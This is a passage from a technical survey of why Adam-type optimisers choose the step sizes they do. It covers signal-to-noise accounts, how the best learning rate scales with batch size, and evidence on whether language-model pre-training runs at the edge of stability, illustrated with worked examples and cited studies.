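In the first row, noise determines the step size, and halving the curvature would change it by only a few per cent. In the last row, noise alone would allow a step size ten times the stable limit of 2/S, but the growing jitter holds it just below that limit. A small batch or a small learning rate makes the first case more likely. Both accounts can be correct for the same optimiser at different settings. The bowl can't show which case applies to a large network, where noise and curvature both change during training.

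### Adam as a sign step shrunk by noise

A separate line of work starts from Adam's whole update and explains it without curvature. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, leave out ε and rewrite the update as

m/√ν = sign(m) / √(1 + (ν − m²)/m²)

If m estimates the mean gradient and ν the mean squared gradient, then ν − m² estimates the variance, and the fraction under the root, (ν − m²)/m², is a noise-to-signal ratio. The sign of m sets the direction in which Adam moves each parameter. The distance is close to η when successive gradients agree and shorter when they don't. Kingma and Ba had already called m̂/√ν̂ a signal-to-noise ratio, and Balles and Hennig added a reason for shrinking the step this way.

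Suppose the optimiser can see only the sign of a noisy gradient, which is correct with probability ρ. Balles and Hennig prove that multiplying this sign by 2ρ − 1 brings it as close as possible to the true sign, in expected squared distance. If the sign is certain, the multiplier is 1. If it is no better than a coin toss, the multiplier is 0. When the errors follow a bell curve, ρ depends only on the ratio of the mean to the noise, and Adam's factor is close to the best one. For the parameter with μ = 0.1 and σ = 1.6, the values are:

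| Batch size | Mean divided by noise | Chance of the right sign | Best multiplier | Adam's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 52% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 98% | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The match is imperfect. Balles and Hennig point out that Adam applies its factor to the sign of m, whereas the table gives the best multiplier for the sign of a single gradient. Also, ν − m² approximates a variance only if the distribution of gradients stays roughly constant over the steps being averaged. With Adam's defaults, m covers about 10 steps and ν about 1,000, so changes in the mean gradient over those 1,000 steps look like noise.

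A bell curve poorly describes the gradients for rare words. In the softmax classifier with 10,000 words and all weights at zero, consider one weight of a word that is correct in 0.1% of examples. If the weight's input is 1, its gradient on a single example is −0.9999 when the word is correct and 0.0001 otherwise. The mean is −0.0009, so the weight should rise. But 999 gradients out of 1,000 are positive, and sign descent lowers the weight on each of those steps. The best multiplier for this sign is −0.998, which would reverse it. RMSProp keeps the size of the rare large gradient, so if ν stays near its average of 0.001, it raises the weight by 0.028η per step on average. For such a parameter, it is therefore misleading to describe dividing by √ν as shrinking an unreliable sign.

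*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) compared Adam with two variants designed to separate the sign from the noise-dependent factor that shrinks the steps. Both variants performed very similarly to Adam, which suggests that the shrinking is secondary. Later experiments on language models found a clearer benefit from it.

### Equal memories make the variance exact

Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, show that the variance interpretation becomes exact when β1 and β2 have the same value β. Let V = ν − m². Substituting the update rules for m and ν and collecting terms gives

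V ← β·V + β(1 − β)·(g − m)²

where m on the right is the average before the new gradient g arrives. So V is, up to a factor of β, a running average of squared surprises. Suppose β = 0.9 and the gradient has been 1 for a long time, so that m = 1, ν = 1 and V = 0, and each step has length η. If the next gradient is 3, m rises to 1.2 and ν to 1.8. The step becomes 1.2/√1.8 = 0.89η. It gets shorter even though the new gradient is larger and points the same way, because the gradient has become less predictable.

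They then derive both averages from a statistical estimation problem. Suppose each gradient comes from a bell curve whose mean and variance change slowly. When a new gradient g arrives, choose the new mean and variance to minimise

−log p(g) + λ·KL(old curve, new curve)

The first term favours a curve that makes g likely. The second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises moving far from the previous estimate. Minimising over the mean gives

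new mean = (λ·m + g)/(1 + λ)

This is Adam's m with β = λ/(1 + λ). Minimising over the variance gives the update for V. Fitting a simple distribution in this way is called variational inference.

The derivation explains the two averages, but Orvieto and Gower acknowledge that it gives no reason for Adam to divide m by √(m² + V). They suggest the best-multiplier result of Balles and Hennig as a starting point for explaining this step. They also prove that no variance formula of this form exists when β1 and β2 differ.

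The "variance" in this account can arise even without minibatches. In a full-batch run that hops between two walls with gradients of 4 and −4, m is close to zero and ν is 16, so V accounts for nearly all of ν. The formula counts the hopping as noise, although it is deterministic and the size of the gradients depends on curvature. Orvieto and Gower found something similar on a quadratic loss with nine parameters in three blocks of very different curvature. V differed between the blocks and changed over time, which they interpret as adaptation to local curvature.

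### Tests on language models

Orvieto and Gower trained more than 1,300 language models to see how much this variance term contributes. For the main comparison, they trained models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens of text, in batches of 256 sequences. The most informative comparison is with Signum, which moves each parameter by η in the direction of the sign of m and has no ν. Dadsetan and colleagues later repeated the comparison and added an optimiser of their own, ZEMA. The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on held-out text, so lower is better.

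| Optimiser | Orvieto and Gower | Dadsetan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 21.86 | 22.79 |
| ZEMA | – | 22.18 |
| Signum | 23.23 | 25.25 |
| RMSProp | 27.04 | 26.71 |
| Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | 53.62 | – |

Signum closes 96% of the gap between gradient descent and Adam, so most of Adam's advantage here doesn't require ν. The remaining gap still matters, since Adam matched Signum's result with three quarters of the training budget. Adding a constant to Signum's denominator gave little or no improvement, which suggests that the variance term helps because it changes during training and differs between parameters. Using β1 = β2 was close to optimal in most settings, and in the tests at different batch sizes it never raised perplexity by more than 0.3.

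ZEMA is a test of whether adapting to minibatch noise is enough on its own. For each parameter, it uses the spread of the gradients within the current batch to estimate how likely the sign of their average is to be correct. It multiplies the sign by a factor based on that probability, then averages the result over time. Variation between steps, including oscillation, doesn't affect this factor. At 160 million parameters, using the learning rate chosen for Adam, ZEMA's final perplexity was 0.61 lower than Adam's, with a 95% interval of ±0.55. Its perplexity was 21.5 higher than Adam's after 0.26 billion tokens, but was lower by the time training reached about 1.1 billion tokens.

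This is good evidence that an optimiser can train a language model well without the variation between steps. It doesn't show that Adam's ν consists mostly of minibatch noise, because two optimisers can reach similar losses with different step sizes. Both papers compare final perplexities, which don't measure how much each part contributes to ν.

### RMSProp fits the account less well

RMSProp divides the current gradient g, rather than m, by √ν. At fixed weights, its average step is still about ημ/√(μ² + σ²/B), so noise slows its average progress just as in Adam. But the mean square of g/√ν is about 1, so a typical step has length η however noisy the gradients are. Progress is slow because most of the steps cancel.

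In the example at batch size 1, RMSProp takes steps of typical length η but advances by only 0.06η per step on average. Adam with β1 = 0.9 reduces the variance of independent errors to a nineteenth, so its typical step is about 0.24η, which is still four times the average progress. The shrinking in the signal-to-noise account therefore requires the average of the gradients as well as ν.

The exact variance formula requires β1 = β2, so it doesn't apply to RMSProp either. RMSProp has β1 = 0, and setting β2 = 0 to match would turn it into sign descent. In both optimisers, though, noise still adds σ²/B to ν and so reduces the effective step size.

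### How the best learning rate changes with batch size

If noise makes up most of ν, a larger batch should raise the effective step size even if η stays the same. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tested a consequence of this in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*. They used the loss ½w², which has a curvature of 1 everywhere, and started from w = 1. With β2 = 0.9 and a fixed total of 4,096 examples, they found the best learning rate for each batch size from 1 to 256. They repeated the search with three levels of noise.

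| Noise variance of one example | Growth in RMSProp's best η from B = 1 to 256 | Exponent of B, RMSProp | Exponent of B, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14-fold | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 63-fold | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 282-fold | 1.02 | 0.96 |

With a fixed number of examples, a batch 256 times larger leaves 1/256 as many steps, so each step has to move the parameters further. In gradient descent, the best learning rate grows almost in proportion to the batch size B at every noise level. In RMSProp, where noise dominates, √ν falls by a factor of √256 = 16, which raises the effective step size 16-fold. The learning rate η then has to rise only by the remaining factor of 16, close to the measured 14. Where the mean gradient dominates, ν hardly changes with B, so the whole increase has to come from η.

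A simple formula makes the intermediate cases explicit. If the weight stayed at its starting point, matching the average movement per example would require

η(B)/η(1) ≈ B·√((r + 1/B)/(r + 1))

where r is the squared curvature divided by the noise variance. For r = 1 and B = 256 this gives 181, well above the measured 63. The likely reason is that the weight moves towards the minimum, where the mean gradient is smaller and noise makes up more of ν. Dang and colleagues found the same trend for Adam, with exponents rising from 0.47 to 0.94.

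These experiments support the σ²/B term, since the differences disappear in gradient descent, which has no ν. But the best learning rate is only indirect evidence about ν, and because the experiments held the curvature fixed, they could not test whether step sizes adapt to it. The simple pattern also did not hold when Dang and colleagues trained a language model with Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, and AdamW for the remaining parameters. The best scaling rule raised the learning rates with the square root of the batch size up to 512,000 tokens, but left them unchanged at one and two million.

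### Protection against rare large errors

Noise can affect performance even if the step size does not track it closely. A single minibatch may produce an extreme gradient, and RMSProp includes that gradient in ν before taking the step. Suppose β2 = 0.999, ν = 1 and the next gradient is 1,000. ν rises to about 1,001, and the parameter moves by 1,000η/√1,001 ≈ 32η, whereas the previous effective step size would have moved it by 1,000η.

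Jin, Liang and Zou (2026), in *Why Adam Can Beat SGD*, turn this protection into a theorem. They assume that the gradient changes smoothly and that the minibatch errors have bounded variance, but they allow rare errors of any size. After T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared gradient norm under Adam is at most of order

1/√(δT)

up to logarithmic factors. For stochastic gradient descent with any fixed step size, they construct problems on which, with probability at least δ, the same average is at least of order 1/(δ√T). If δ is 0.01, the factors that depend on δ are 10 for Adam and 100 for gradient descent. The lower bound also holds for step sizes that follow a schedule fixed in advance, because such a schedule can't react to an extreme gradient.

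The central step of the proof concerns the total squared movement of each parameter. In gradient descent, it is proportional to the sum of all squared gradients, which one extreme value can dominate. With ν in the denominator, each term is approximately

g_t² / (constant + g₁² + … + g_t²)

and the sum of these terms grows only logarithmically with the total. The result allows β1 = 0, so it covers an RMSProp-type update, and Jin and colleagues attribute the improvement to ν rather than to momentum.

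The theorem sets β2 = 1 − 1/T. In a run of 100,000 steps this is 0.99999, so ν averages over the whole run and can't closely follow the noise, or anything else, at the current weights. With a fixed β2, the bound has an error term that doesn't vanish. The result gives a reason dividing by √ν can help when gradients are noisy, but it doesn't identify what the step size tracks. It also doesn't establish that Adam is faster in a typical run, because it only compares guarantees.

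### Adam's advantage without noise

If robustness to noise were the main reason for Adam's success, larger batches should reduce its lead over gradient descent. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, using two image tasks and three language tasks. They trained with several batch sizes up to the full dataset and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They also compared runs after similar numbers of steps, because larger batches give fewer steps per pass through the data.

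On the language tasks, Adam's lead over gradient descent grew with batch size and was greatest with the full batch. Beyond a certain batch size, gradient descent made about the same progress per step even as the noise fell further, while Adam kept improving. Momentum doesn't explain the difference, because Adam without momentum, which is RMSProp with a correction for the starting value of ν, still beat gradient descent with momentum at large batch sizes.

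Sign descent changed even more. With small batches it could be worse than gradient descent, but with the full batch and momentum it closed most of the gap to Adam and sometimes outperformed it. We would expect this improvement from the rare-word example. With one example per step, the sign of the gradient is wrong 99.9% of the time, but with 1,024 examples, about 64% of batches contain the word, and in those the sign is correct.

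Noise can still affect how sign-like steps compare with gradient descent, and so can uneven curvature. In Balles and Hennig's tests on quadratics with 100 parameters, gradient descent did far better than sign descent when curvatures were similar and there was no noise, but adding noise removed most of the difference. Sign descent did clearly better when curvatures varied widely and the steep directions lined up with individual parameters.

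Adam keeps its advantage with full-batch gradients, where σ²/B is zero, so noise isn't necessary for that advantage. But we can't infer from this how much of ν is noise at batch size 1, because changing the batch size changes what ν contains. Kunstner and colleagues don't rule out that noise with many extreme values describes small-batch training better than a bell curve does.

The opposite inference also fails. In the softmax classifier, rare words get larger step sizes whether their ν comes from noise or from the mean gradient. The correction for word frequency is stronger with very large batches, which may be one reason Adam's advantage grows with batch size. Uneven word frequencies could therefore explain Adam's advantage at both batch sizes, even though ν is almost entirely noise with small batches and contains no noise with the large ones.

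## Do language models train at the stability limit?

In full-batch training, oscillation raises ν until the effective step size falls to the stability limit. This can explain the step sizes in language model training, the case that matters most in practice, only if that training also reaches the limit with minibatches and Adam. If the step sizes stay far below the limit, minibatch noise or the slope of the loss determines ν instead.

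In early measurements of minibatch stochastic gradient descent, the sharpness of the full training loss stayed below 2/η, especially with small batches. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues nevertheless noticed behaviour resembling a stability limit. Updates raised the expected training loss at some points and lowered it at others, whereas updates with a smaller step size or a larger batch would have lowered it consistently. They left open how to define stability when every update is random.

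### Stability when updates are random

Each minibatch has its own loss, and therefore its own curvature. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* illustrates the consequences with two training examples whose losses are ½x² and (3/2)x². With batch size 1 and η = 1, each step multiplies x by 1 − 1 = 0 or by 1 − 3 = −2, with equal chance. After ten steps, x is at the minimum with probability 1,023/1,024, and otherwise it is 1,024 times as far from the minimum as at the start.

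This process is unstable in the mean-square sense, which requires the average of x² to stay bounded, because that average doubles at every step. It is still Lyapunov stable, since that definition concerns the growth of a typical run, and a typical run goes to zero.

Mean-square stability gives a simple limit for one parameter. Suppose the curvature h varies between examples with mean S and variance v. For a batch of size B the variance is v/B, and the average of (1 − ηh)² is below 1 when

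η < 2S / (S² + v/B)

In the example, S = 2 and v = 1, so the limit is 0.8 at batch size 1, compared with 1 for the full batch. The difference can be much larger, for instance when 1% of examples have curvature 100 and the rest have none, so that S = 1 and v = 99.

| Batch size B | Largest stable η | Largest stable η/B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.0018 |
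| 10,000 | 1.98 | 0.0002 |

With small batches, the limit applies to the ratio η/B, so halving the batch size has the same effect on stability as doubling the learning rate. With large batches, it applies to η alone and approaches the full-batch value of 2/S. A run near the small-batch limit is at a noise-driven edge of stability, while a run near the large-batch limit is at the deterministic edge. The same formulas hold for Adam with a fixed ν and no momentum, if h is the curvature after preconditioning.

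Noise lowers the stability limit only when it makes the curvature vary. Noise that only shifts the gradient, as in the noisy bowl discussed earlier, makes x jitter but leaves the limit at 2/S.

### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, proposed a quantity that settles at 2/η in minibatch training, which they call batch sharpness:

batch sharpness = E[g_Bᵀ·H_B·g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

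Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one minibatch, and E averages over minibatches. With the full batch, batch sharpness is the curvature along the gradient. When batch sharpness exceeds 2/η, to leading order, a step raises the loss on average on the minibatch that produced it.

When a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet were trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with plain stochastic gradient descent, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there at every batch size, while full-batch sharpness settled lower. Raising η or reducing the batch size during training made the loss spike, and batch sharpness then returned to 2/η. Full-batch sharpness had been below both the old and the new value of 2/η, so it can't explain the spike.

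These spikes are better evidence than the plateau. Noisy gradients make the weights oscillate around a minimum at any fixed step size, even where curvature is low, and Andreyev and Beneventano show that a similar ratio then equals about 2/η regardless of the curvature. If noise alone causes the oscillation, a larger step size only widens it. They also added random noise to full-batch gradients, and the full-batch sharpness still rose to 2/η, even when the noise had the same covariance as minibatch noise. So the lower sharpness in minibatch training seems to require curvature that varies between batches.

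Batch sharpness marks the stability limit only approximately. Andreyev and Beneventano prove that the average squared minibatch gradient grows exponentially when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a certain margin. In the example with the two losses, batch sharpness is (1 + 27)/(1 + 9) = 2.8, which equals 2/η at η = 0.71, but the average of x² diverges only when η exceeds 0.8. Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments cover only image classification, without momentum or adaptive step sizes.

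### Minibatch Adam on images

Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues found that momentum changes the level at which batch sharpness settles (*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, 2026). With momentum coefficient β, this plateau is 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β)/η for large ones, where η multiplies a running sum of gradients. Adam instead uses a running average, which scales each gradient by 1 − β1, so at β1 = 0.9 the plateaus become 2/η and 38/η. In Adam's convention, momentum therefore raises the limit 19-fold with large batches but leaves it unchanged with small ones. This makes sense because momentum stabilises an oscillation by cancelling gradients that alternate in sign, and minibatch errors don't alternate.

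*Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) measured both kinds of sharpness while training a ResNet-32 with Adam. With full-batch gradients on 1,000 images, the effective sharpness late in training was about 37, close to the threshold of 38. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the effective sharpness on the training batch was only 6 to 10. A second algorithm gave nearly the same values, so estimation error doesn't explain the gap.

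By the full-batch criterion, these minibatch runs were far from the edge. But with β2 = 0.95, raising η from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the effective sharpness by only about a third, whereas it would have grown tenfold if ν and the curvature had stayed the same. Itin also computed batch sharpness with Adam's preconditioner and multiplied it by η. The product was between 2.8 and 4.3 in all 16 runs, much closer to the small-batch plateau of 2 than to 38. Itin considers this consistent with a stochastic stability limit, but notes that it doesn't establish where that limit lies for Adam.

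### Two kinds of edge in one language model

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez and colleagues tested directly whether language models with 150 million parameters train at the stability limit. They trained the models with Adam on 3 billion tokens of web text, using batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences and the best learning rate for each batch size. Each sequence had 1,024 tokens.

The test starts from a saved checkpoint and checks whether training would diverge if the curvature and ν stayed as they were. It replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation based on the Gauss-Newton matrix and freezes ν at its recent average. It then runs stochastic gradient descent with this fixed preconditioner for up to 10% of the original token budget, and counts a run as divergent if its loss reaches 100. The test is repeated with the learning rate and the batch size each multiplied by ¼, ½,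 1, 2 and 4, except that a batch size of 1 can only be increased. Each combination is run with ten random data orders.

Most checkpoints were within a factor of two of the stability boundary, and halving the learning rate always gave a stable run. The shape of the boundary depended on the batch size. At batch sizes 1 and 64, it followed a constant ratio η/B, so a larger batch could compensate for a larger learning rate. At 1,024, it was a maximum η that larger batches did not change. The table above describes both kinds of edge. In a separate set of runs with a constant learning rate, the model with batches of 1,024 was at both edges at once, since it diverged if η was raised or B was cut.

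In a few cases, halving η and B together made a stable setting unstable. This cannot happen to a mean-square stable process. Meterez and colleagues suggest that training is sometimes stable only in the typical-run sense, like the process that multiplies x by 0 or −2.

The description of the test doesn't mention momentum, and neither do the stability formulas it is compared with. If the test runs used no momentum, the cutoff found at batch size 1,024 corresponds to an effective sharpness of about 2, far below the threshold of 38 for Adam with momentum. The result would then show that the model was near the stability limit for its step sizes without momentum, but not necessarily near the limit for Adam's full update.

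### Curvature in the output layer

Meterez and colleagues also estimated the eigenvalues of the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix, with and without Adam's preconditioner. These estimates are more direct evidence about the step sizes because they show which differences in curvature the step sizes remove.

At batch sizes 1 and 64, the preconditioned matrices had a distinct group of large eigenvalues, about as many as there were tokens in the vocabulary, and most of the corresponding eigenvectors lay in the output layer. This group was absent at batch size 1,024. Their explanation is that curvature in the output layer differs mainly between individual parameters, so large-batch Adam can remove the differences completely, while small-batch Adam corrects only for their square root.

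The softmax classifier discussed earlier leads to the same prediction, since its √ν is proportional to a word's curvature with very large batches but only to the square root of that curvature with small ones. With small batches, a 100-fold difference in curvature between two words therefore leaves a tenfold difference in effective curvature.

The classifier matches real networks less well on the batch size at which the change happens. In the classifier, this is about one divided by the word's frequency, or roughly 8,000 tokens for an average word in this vocabulary of 8,192. But batches of 64 sequences, which contain 65,536 tokens, still showed the small-batch pattern. Unlike in the classifier, where a word always has the same input, the inputs in a real network vary, so a word's gradients partly cancel in the mean and the noise remains important up to larger batches.

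Large-batch Adam can correct for curvature in this layer in two ways. The gradient's mean may be proportional to curvature because both depend on word frequency, or oscillation may raise ν in the sharply curved directions. The eigenvalues look the same in both cases.

At batch size 1,024, one type of hidden layer also had a few extreme eigenvalues, both positive and negative. Meterez and colleagues suspect that these come from neurons that almost never activate. The gradients for such neurons are nearly always zero, so ν becomes tiny and the effective step size becomes enormous. For these parameters, the step size reflects a lack of gradients rather than low curvature.

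### More than a hundred training runs

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, covered many more settings, testing over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 AdamW runs, with models from 43 to 787 million parameters. They also froze ν and used a quadratic approximation, but kept momentum and weight decay. At each checkpoint, they simulated 25 or 50 steps at a range of learning rates and recorded the lowest rate at which the weights moved more than a set distance away. They counted a checkpoint as being at the edge if this critical learning rate was between 0.9 and 1.1 times the one in use.

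The table shows results from the phase of constant learning rate, leaving out learning rates that were too high for stable training.

| Parameters | Learning rates | Critical rate 0.9 to 1.2 times the actual rate | At the edge (0.9 to 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 million | 0.0003 to 0.01 | 51 of 60 checkpoints | 35 |
| 344 million | 0.0003 to 0.005 | 43 of 50 | 31 |
| 787 million | 0.0003 to 0.00125 | 29 of 30 | 19 |

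The smallest of these models was trained at six learning rates spanning a 32-fold range, and at most checkpoints the critical rate was close to the learning rate in use. If the critical rate were fixed, it could be close to only one or two of the six. This is the best evidence that stability regulates the training of language models, because it rules out that the runs were near the limit only because someone had tuned the learning rate to the highest value that worked.

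Above these ranges, training continued even though the simulations exploded at the learning rate in use. At a learning rate of 0.04, the critical rate was on average only about a tenth of the actual rate, and the final loss was worse. For the largest model, the critical rate began to fall clearly below the actual rate at 0.0025, which was also that model's best learning rate.

The edge disappeared in two situations, one of which was training with small batches. The 43-million-parameter model stayed near the edge for most of training at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 sequences. At 256, it was near the edge only early in training, and after step 3,600 no tested learning rate caused an explosion. On five text datasets, the batch size at which the edge appeared correlated strongly with the largest batch size that still gave a near-optimal final loss.

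The other was a large cut in the learning rate. After a cut to 30% of its previous value, 35 of the 41 remaining checkpoints had no explosion at any tested learning rate. After smaller cuts, the edge sometimes came back. With a cut to 70%, it returned at 26 of 36 checkpoints when the starting rate was 0.008, at 7 when it was 0.004, and at none when it was 0.0005. Meterez and colleagues also saw their runs leave the edge as the learning rate decayed, and the curvature then grew again.

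### Negative curvature

Cai and colleagues also found that the quadratic approximation fails for a reason unrelated to step size. At most checkpoints, the loss curved downwards in some directions. Along a direction with curvature −a, each step at learning rate η multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηa, which is above 1 for every positive η. The approximation therefore diverges at any learning rate, though more slowly at smaller ones. The real training run remains stable because the curvature changes as the weights move.

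They call this the edge of convexity because the negative curvature was small. After warm-up, the most negative effective curvature was usually less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. The most negative direction on one minibatch was almost unrelated to that on another. They therefore measured the negative curvature with a procedure that draws a new minibatch at every step, so that directions specific to one batch average out.

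To test for the edge of stability separately, they added a quadratic penalty just large enough to cancel the most negative curvature. If the effective curvatures range from −3 to 38, the penalty shifts them to between 0 and 41. This also lowers the critical learning rate, by about 7% in this example. At one checkpoint where they compared penalties, there was a sharp boundary between stable and exploding learning rates only with the penalty.

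Negative curvature doesn't help to explain the size of Adam's steps, because it sets no upper limit on them.

### Why the studies disagree about small batches

The two studies agree that large-batch training runs near the stability limit. Meterez and colleagues also find a stability limit at batch sizes 1 and 64, whereas Cai and colleagues find none at batch size 256 after the early phase of training. In comments on an earlier version of Cai and colleagues' study, Meterez and colleagues point to differences in design.

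One difference is that Cai and colleagues changed only the learning rate. That experiment can't distinguish the two kinds of edge, but it shouldn't hide a noise-driven edge, because raising η at a fixed batch size also raises η/B.

The length of the simulation is a more likely cause. A displacement must grow by about 26% per step to get from 1 to Cai and colleagues' cutoff of 100,000 in 50 steps. Meterez and colleagues ran their simulations for a fixed number of tokens, or about 4,600 steps at batch size 64, so growth of 0.25% per step is enough. Instabilities caused by noise can also depend on a rare series of batches, which a short simulation with a single data order may miss.

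A long simulation can run for longer than its quadratic approximation stays accurate. Halfway through training, Meterez and colleagues' approximation predicted the fall in the loss accurately for less than 2% of the token budget, and for hardly any of it at batch sizes 1 and 64, but the stability test at the same checkpoints ran for up to 10%. A divergence that takes thousands of steps to develop in the approximation may never happen in the real run, because the curvature will have changed in the meantime. The approximation was much better near the end of training, but by then the learning rate had decayed.

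The studies also define the edge differently. Meterez and colleagues would count a run that would diverge at 1.6 times its learning rate, because it is within a factor of two of the boundary, but Cai and colleagues would not. Meterez and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for each batch size, while Cai and colleagues scaled theirs with the square root of the batch size.

How the papers handle negative curvature probably matters less. Meterez and colleagues leave it out by using the Gauss-Newton matrix, and Cai and colleagues cancel it with the penalty. The penalty raises every effective curvature, so it makes explosions more likely and can't explain why Cai and colleagues saw fewer of them.

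Nobody has yet run both tests on the same small-batch checkpoints. On present evidence, small-batch training is probably within about a factor of two of a noise-driven limit. It is less clear that this limit holds the step size in place, as it does in full-batch training.

### Freezing ν removes the feedback

Both tests hold ν fixed, so they measure how close the current step sizes are to the limit but not how ν reached its current value. Freezing ν also makes some updates unrealistic. Cai and colleagues call this an idealisation that requires ν to change little during the simulation, but with their β2 of 0.95, real training would replace 72% of ν within 25 steps and 92% within 50.

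Rare words show the effect most clearly. Suppose β2 = 0.99 and a word's gradient has usually had size 1, but the word then doesn't appear for 1,000 steps. Its √ν shrinks to 0.0066. If the word returns with a gradient of size 1, the step is 152η with ν frozen, but only about 10η in RMSProp, which updates ν before taking the step. Meterez and colleagues found that almost every setting diverged after a single spike of this kind, until they removed the 1% of sequences with the most extreme preconditioned curvature. Cai and colleagues removed sequences with rare words for a similar reason. Both results therefore describe stability on filtered data.

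When the learning rate η changes, a run can stay near the stability limit in two ways. Either ν adjusts, as in the full-batch bowl, where √ν is proportional to η, or ν mostly reflects minibatch noise or the slope of the loss, and training moves to weights with a different curvature. Cai and colleagues' results across a 32-fold range of learning rates are compatible with both explanations, and so are Itin's measurements.

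After a sudden cut in the learning rate, many runs stayed below the stability limit for the rest of training. If oscillation made up most of ν, then ν would have shrunk soon after the cut, and the effective step size would have returned to the limit within a few multiples of ν's 20-step memory. This suggests that something other than oscillation, most likely minibatch noise, kept ν high. Runs that had a low learning rate from the start did reach the limit, perhaps because they had time to move to more sharply curved regions. To test this, researchers would have to record ν and the unpreconditioned Hessian separately before and after a change in the learning rate, which neither study reports.

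## Does the optimiser only respond to curvature, or also change it?

A network's Hessian depends on its weights, which the optimiser changes, so the optimiser can change the curvature as well as respond to it. Saying that a step size adapts to curvature suggests that the curvature is fixed, as it is for a quadratic loss. When a network's training run returns to the stability limit after a change in learning rate, ν, the curvature or both may have changed.

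In *How Does Adaptive Optimization Impact Local Neural Network Geometry?*, Jiang, Malik and Li (2022) demonstrated this dependence by training a network once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum. They picked a point from each run with the same training loss, then ran stochastic gradient descent from both. It reached a lower loss from the Adam point. Only the starting weights differed, so Adam had found a region that was easier to train in, even for another optimiser.

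### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

In the earlier valley example, hopping between the walls carried gradient descent to a wider part of the valley. In a general loss, the push toward wider regions comes from the third derivatives. When the weights are displaced by x along the sharpest direction u, these derivatives add ½x²·∇(uᵀHu) to the gradient, with u held fixed. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) showed in *Self-Stabilization* that this term equals ½x²·∇S, where S = uᵀHu is the curvature along u. Holding u fixed doesn't affect the result, because the turning of u as the weights move changes S by 2S·uᵀdu, which is zero since u has length 1.

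Each step of gradient descent therefore includes a small step of −½ηx²·∇S, which lowers the sharpness. The ordinary downhill movement usually raises it, at a rate r = ⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩. If y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the two effects combine into

x ← −(1 + ηy)·x

y ← y + η·(r − ½x²·‖∇S‖²)

With η = 0.01, r = 100 and ‖∇S‖² = 2,000,000, the limit is 200, and without oscillation the sharpness would rise by 1 per step. Starting at the limit with x = 0.001, the sharpness climbs to about 220 in 24 steps, while |x| grows to 0.012. By then the oscillation is large enough to lower the sharpness. |x| peaks at 0.031 on step 31, and by step 37 the sharpness has fallen to about 170. The oscillation then dies away and the sharpness starts climbing again.

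Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent in this regime stays close to a constrained method, which moves downhill on the loss but removes any part of the step that would push the sharpness above 2/η. The proof assumes that the sharpness would otherwise keep rising and that only one direction has curvature at that limit.

Adaptive optimisers follow the same gradients, so instability also pushes them away from sharply curved regions. But changes in ν can restore stability too, so their sharpness need not fall. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes the difference as one of kind. In its account, instability pushes non-adaptive methods away from sharply curved regions, whereas adaptive methods can enter them and remain stable. Full-batch Adam at small learning rates fits this description, since its sharpness kept rising after training reached the edge of stability. The push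 can still act in such runs, keeping sharpness lower than it would otherwise be.

### Why a push towards flatness speeds up training

The earlier loss with two weights u and v, ½(uv − 1)², shows how an adaptive optimiser benefits from the push. Its sharpness at a minimum is u² + v². Suppose Scalar RMSProp with β2 = 0 and η = 0.1 oscillates across the minimum at u = 10, v = 0.1, where the sharpness is about 100, with v alternating between 0.15 and 0.05. The slope along u is 0.075 on one side and −0.025 on the other, so they do not cancel. Dividing these slopes by the gradient norm, about 5 on both sides, and multiplying by −η gives steps along u of −0.0015 and +0.0005.

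Each pair of hops therefore lowers u by 0.001 and the sharpness by 0.02. After about 10,000 steps, both weights are close to 1 and the sharpness is close to 2. The effective step size is still 2/S, which has grown from 0.02 to 1.

Cohen and colleagues call this mechanism "acceleration via regularization". In the central flow of Scalar RMSProp at the edge of stability, η affects only the strength of the push towards flatter regions, ½σ²·∇S, where σ² is the variance of the oscillation. This variance grows with η. When β2 = 0, it is about η²/4, so doubling η quadruples the push.

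The immediate effect of a larger push is often to slow training down. By the chain rule, the loss falls at the rate

(2/S)·(‖∇L‖² − ½σ²·r)

and r is positive whenever moving downhill raises the sharpness. Suppose ‖∇L‖² = 1, S = 100, and the push cancels a fifth of the progress. The loss then falls at a rate of 0.016 instead of 0.02. If the sharpness later reaches 200 without the push but only 50 with it, the rates become 0.01 and 0.032 for the same gradient. A larger learning rate can thus lead to larger steps, but only after the optimiser has moved to flatter weights.

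### Removing the push

Cohen and colleagues tested this by removing the ∇S term from the flow. For Scalar RMSProp, they compared three flows from the same starting point on the Mamba network trained on sequences. Two kept the ∇S term and had different learning rates, and the third left it out, giving dw/dt = −(2/S)·∇L. Each flow used a step size of 2/S, with S measured at its own weights.

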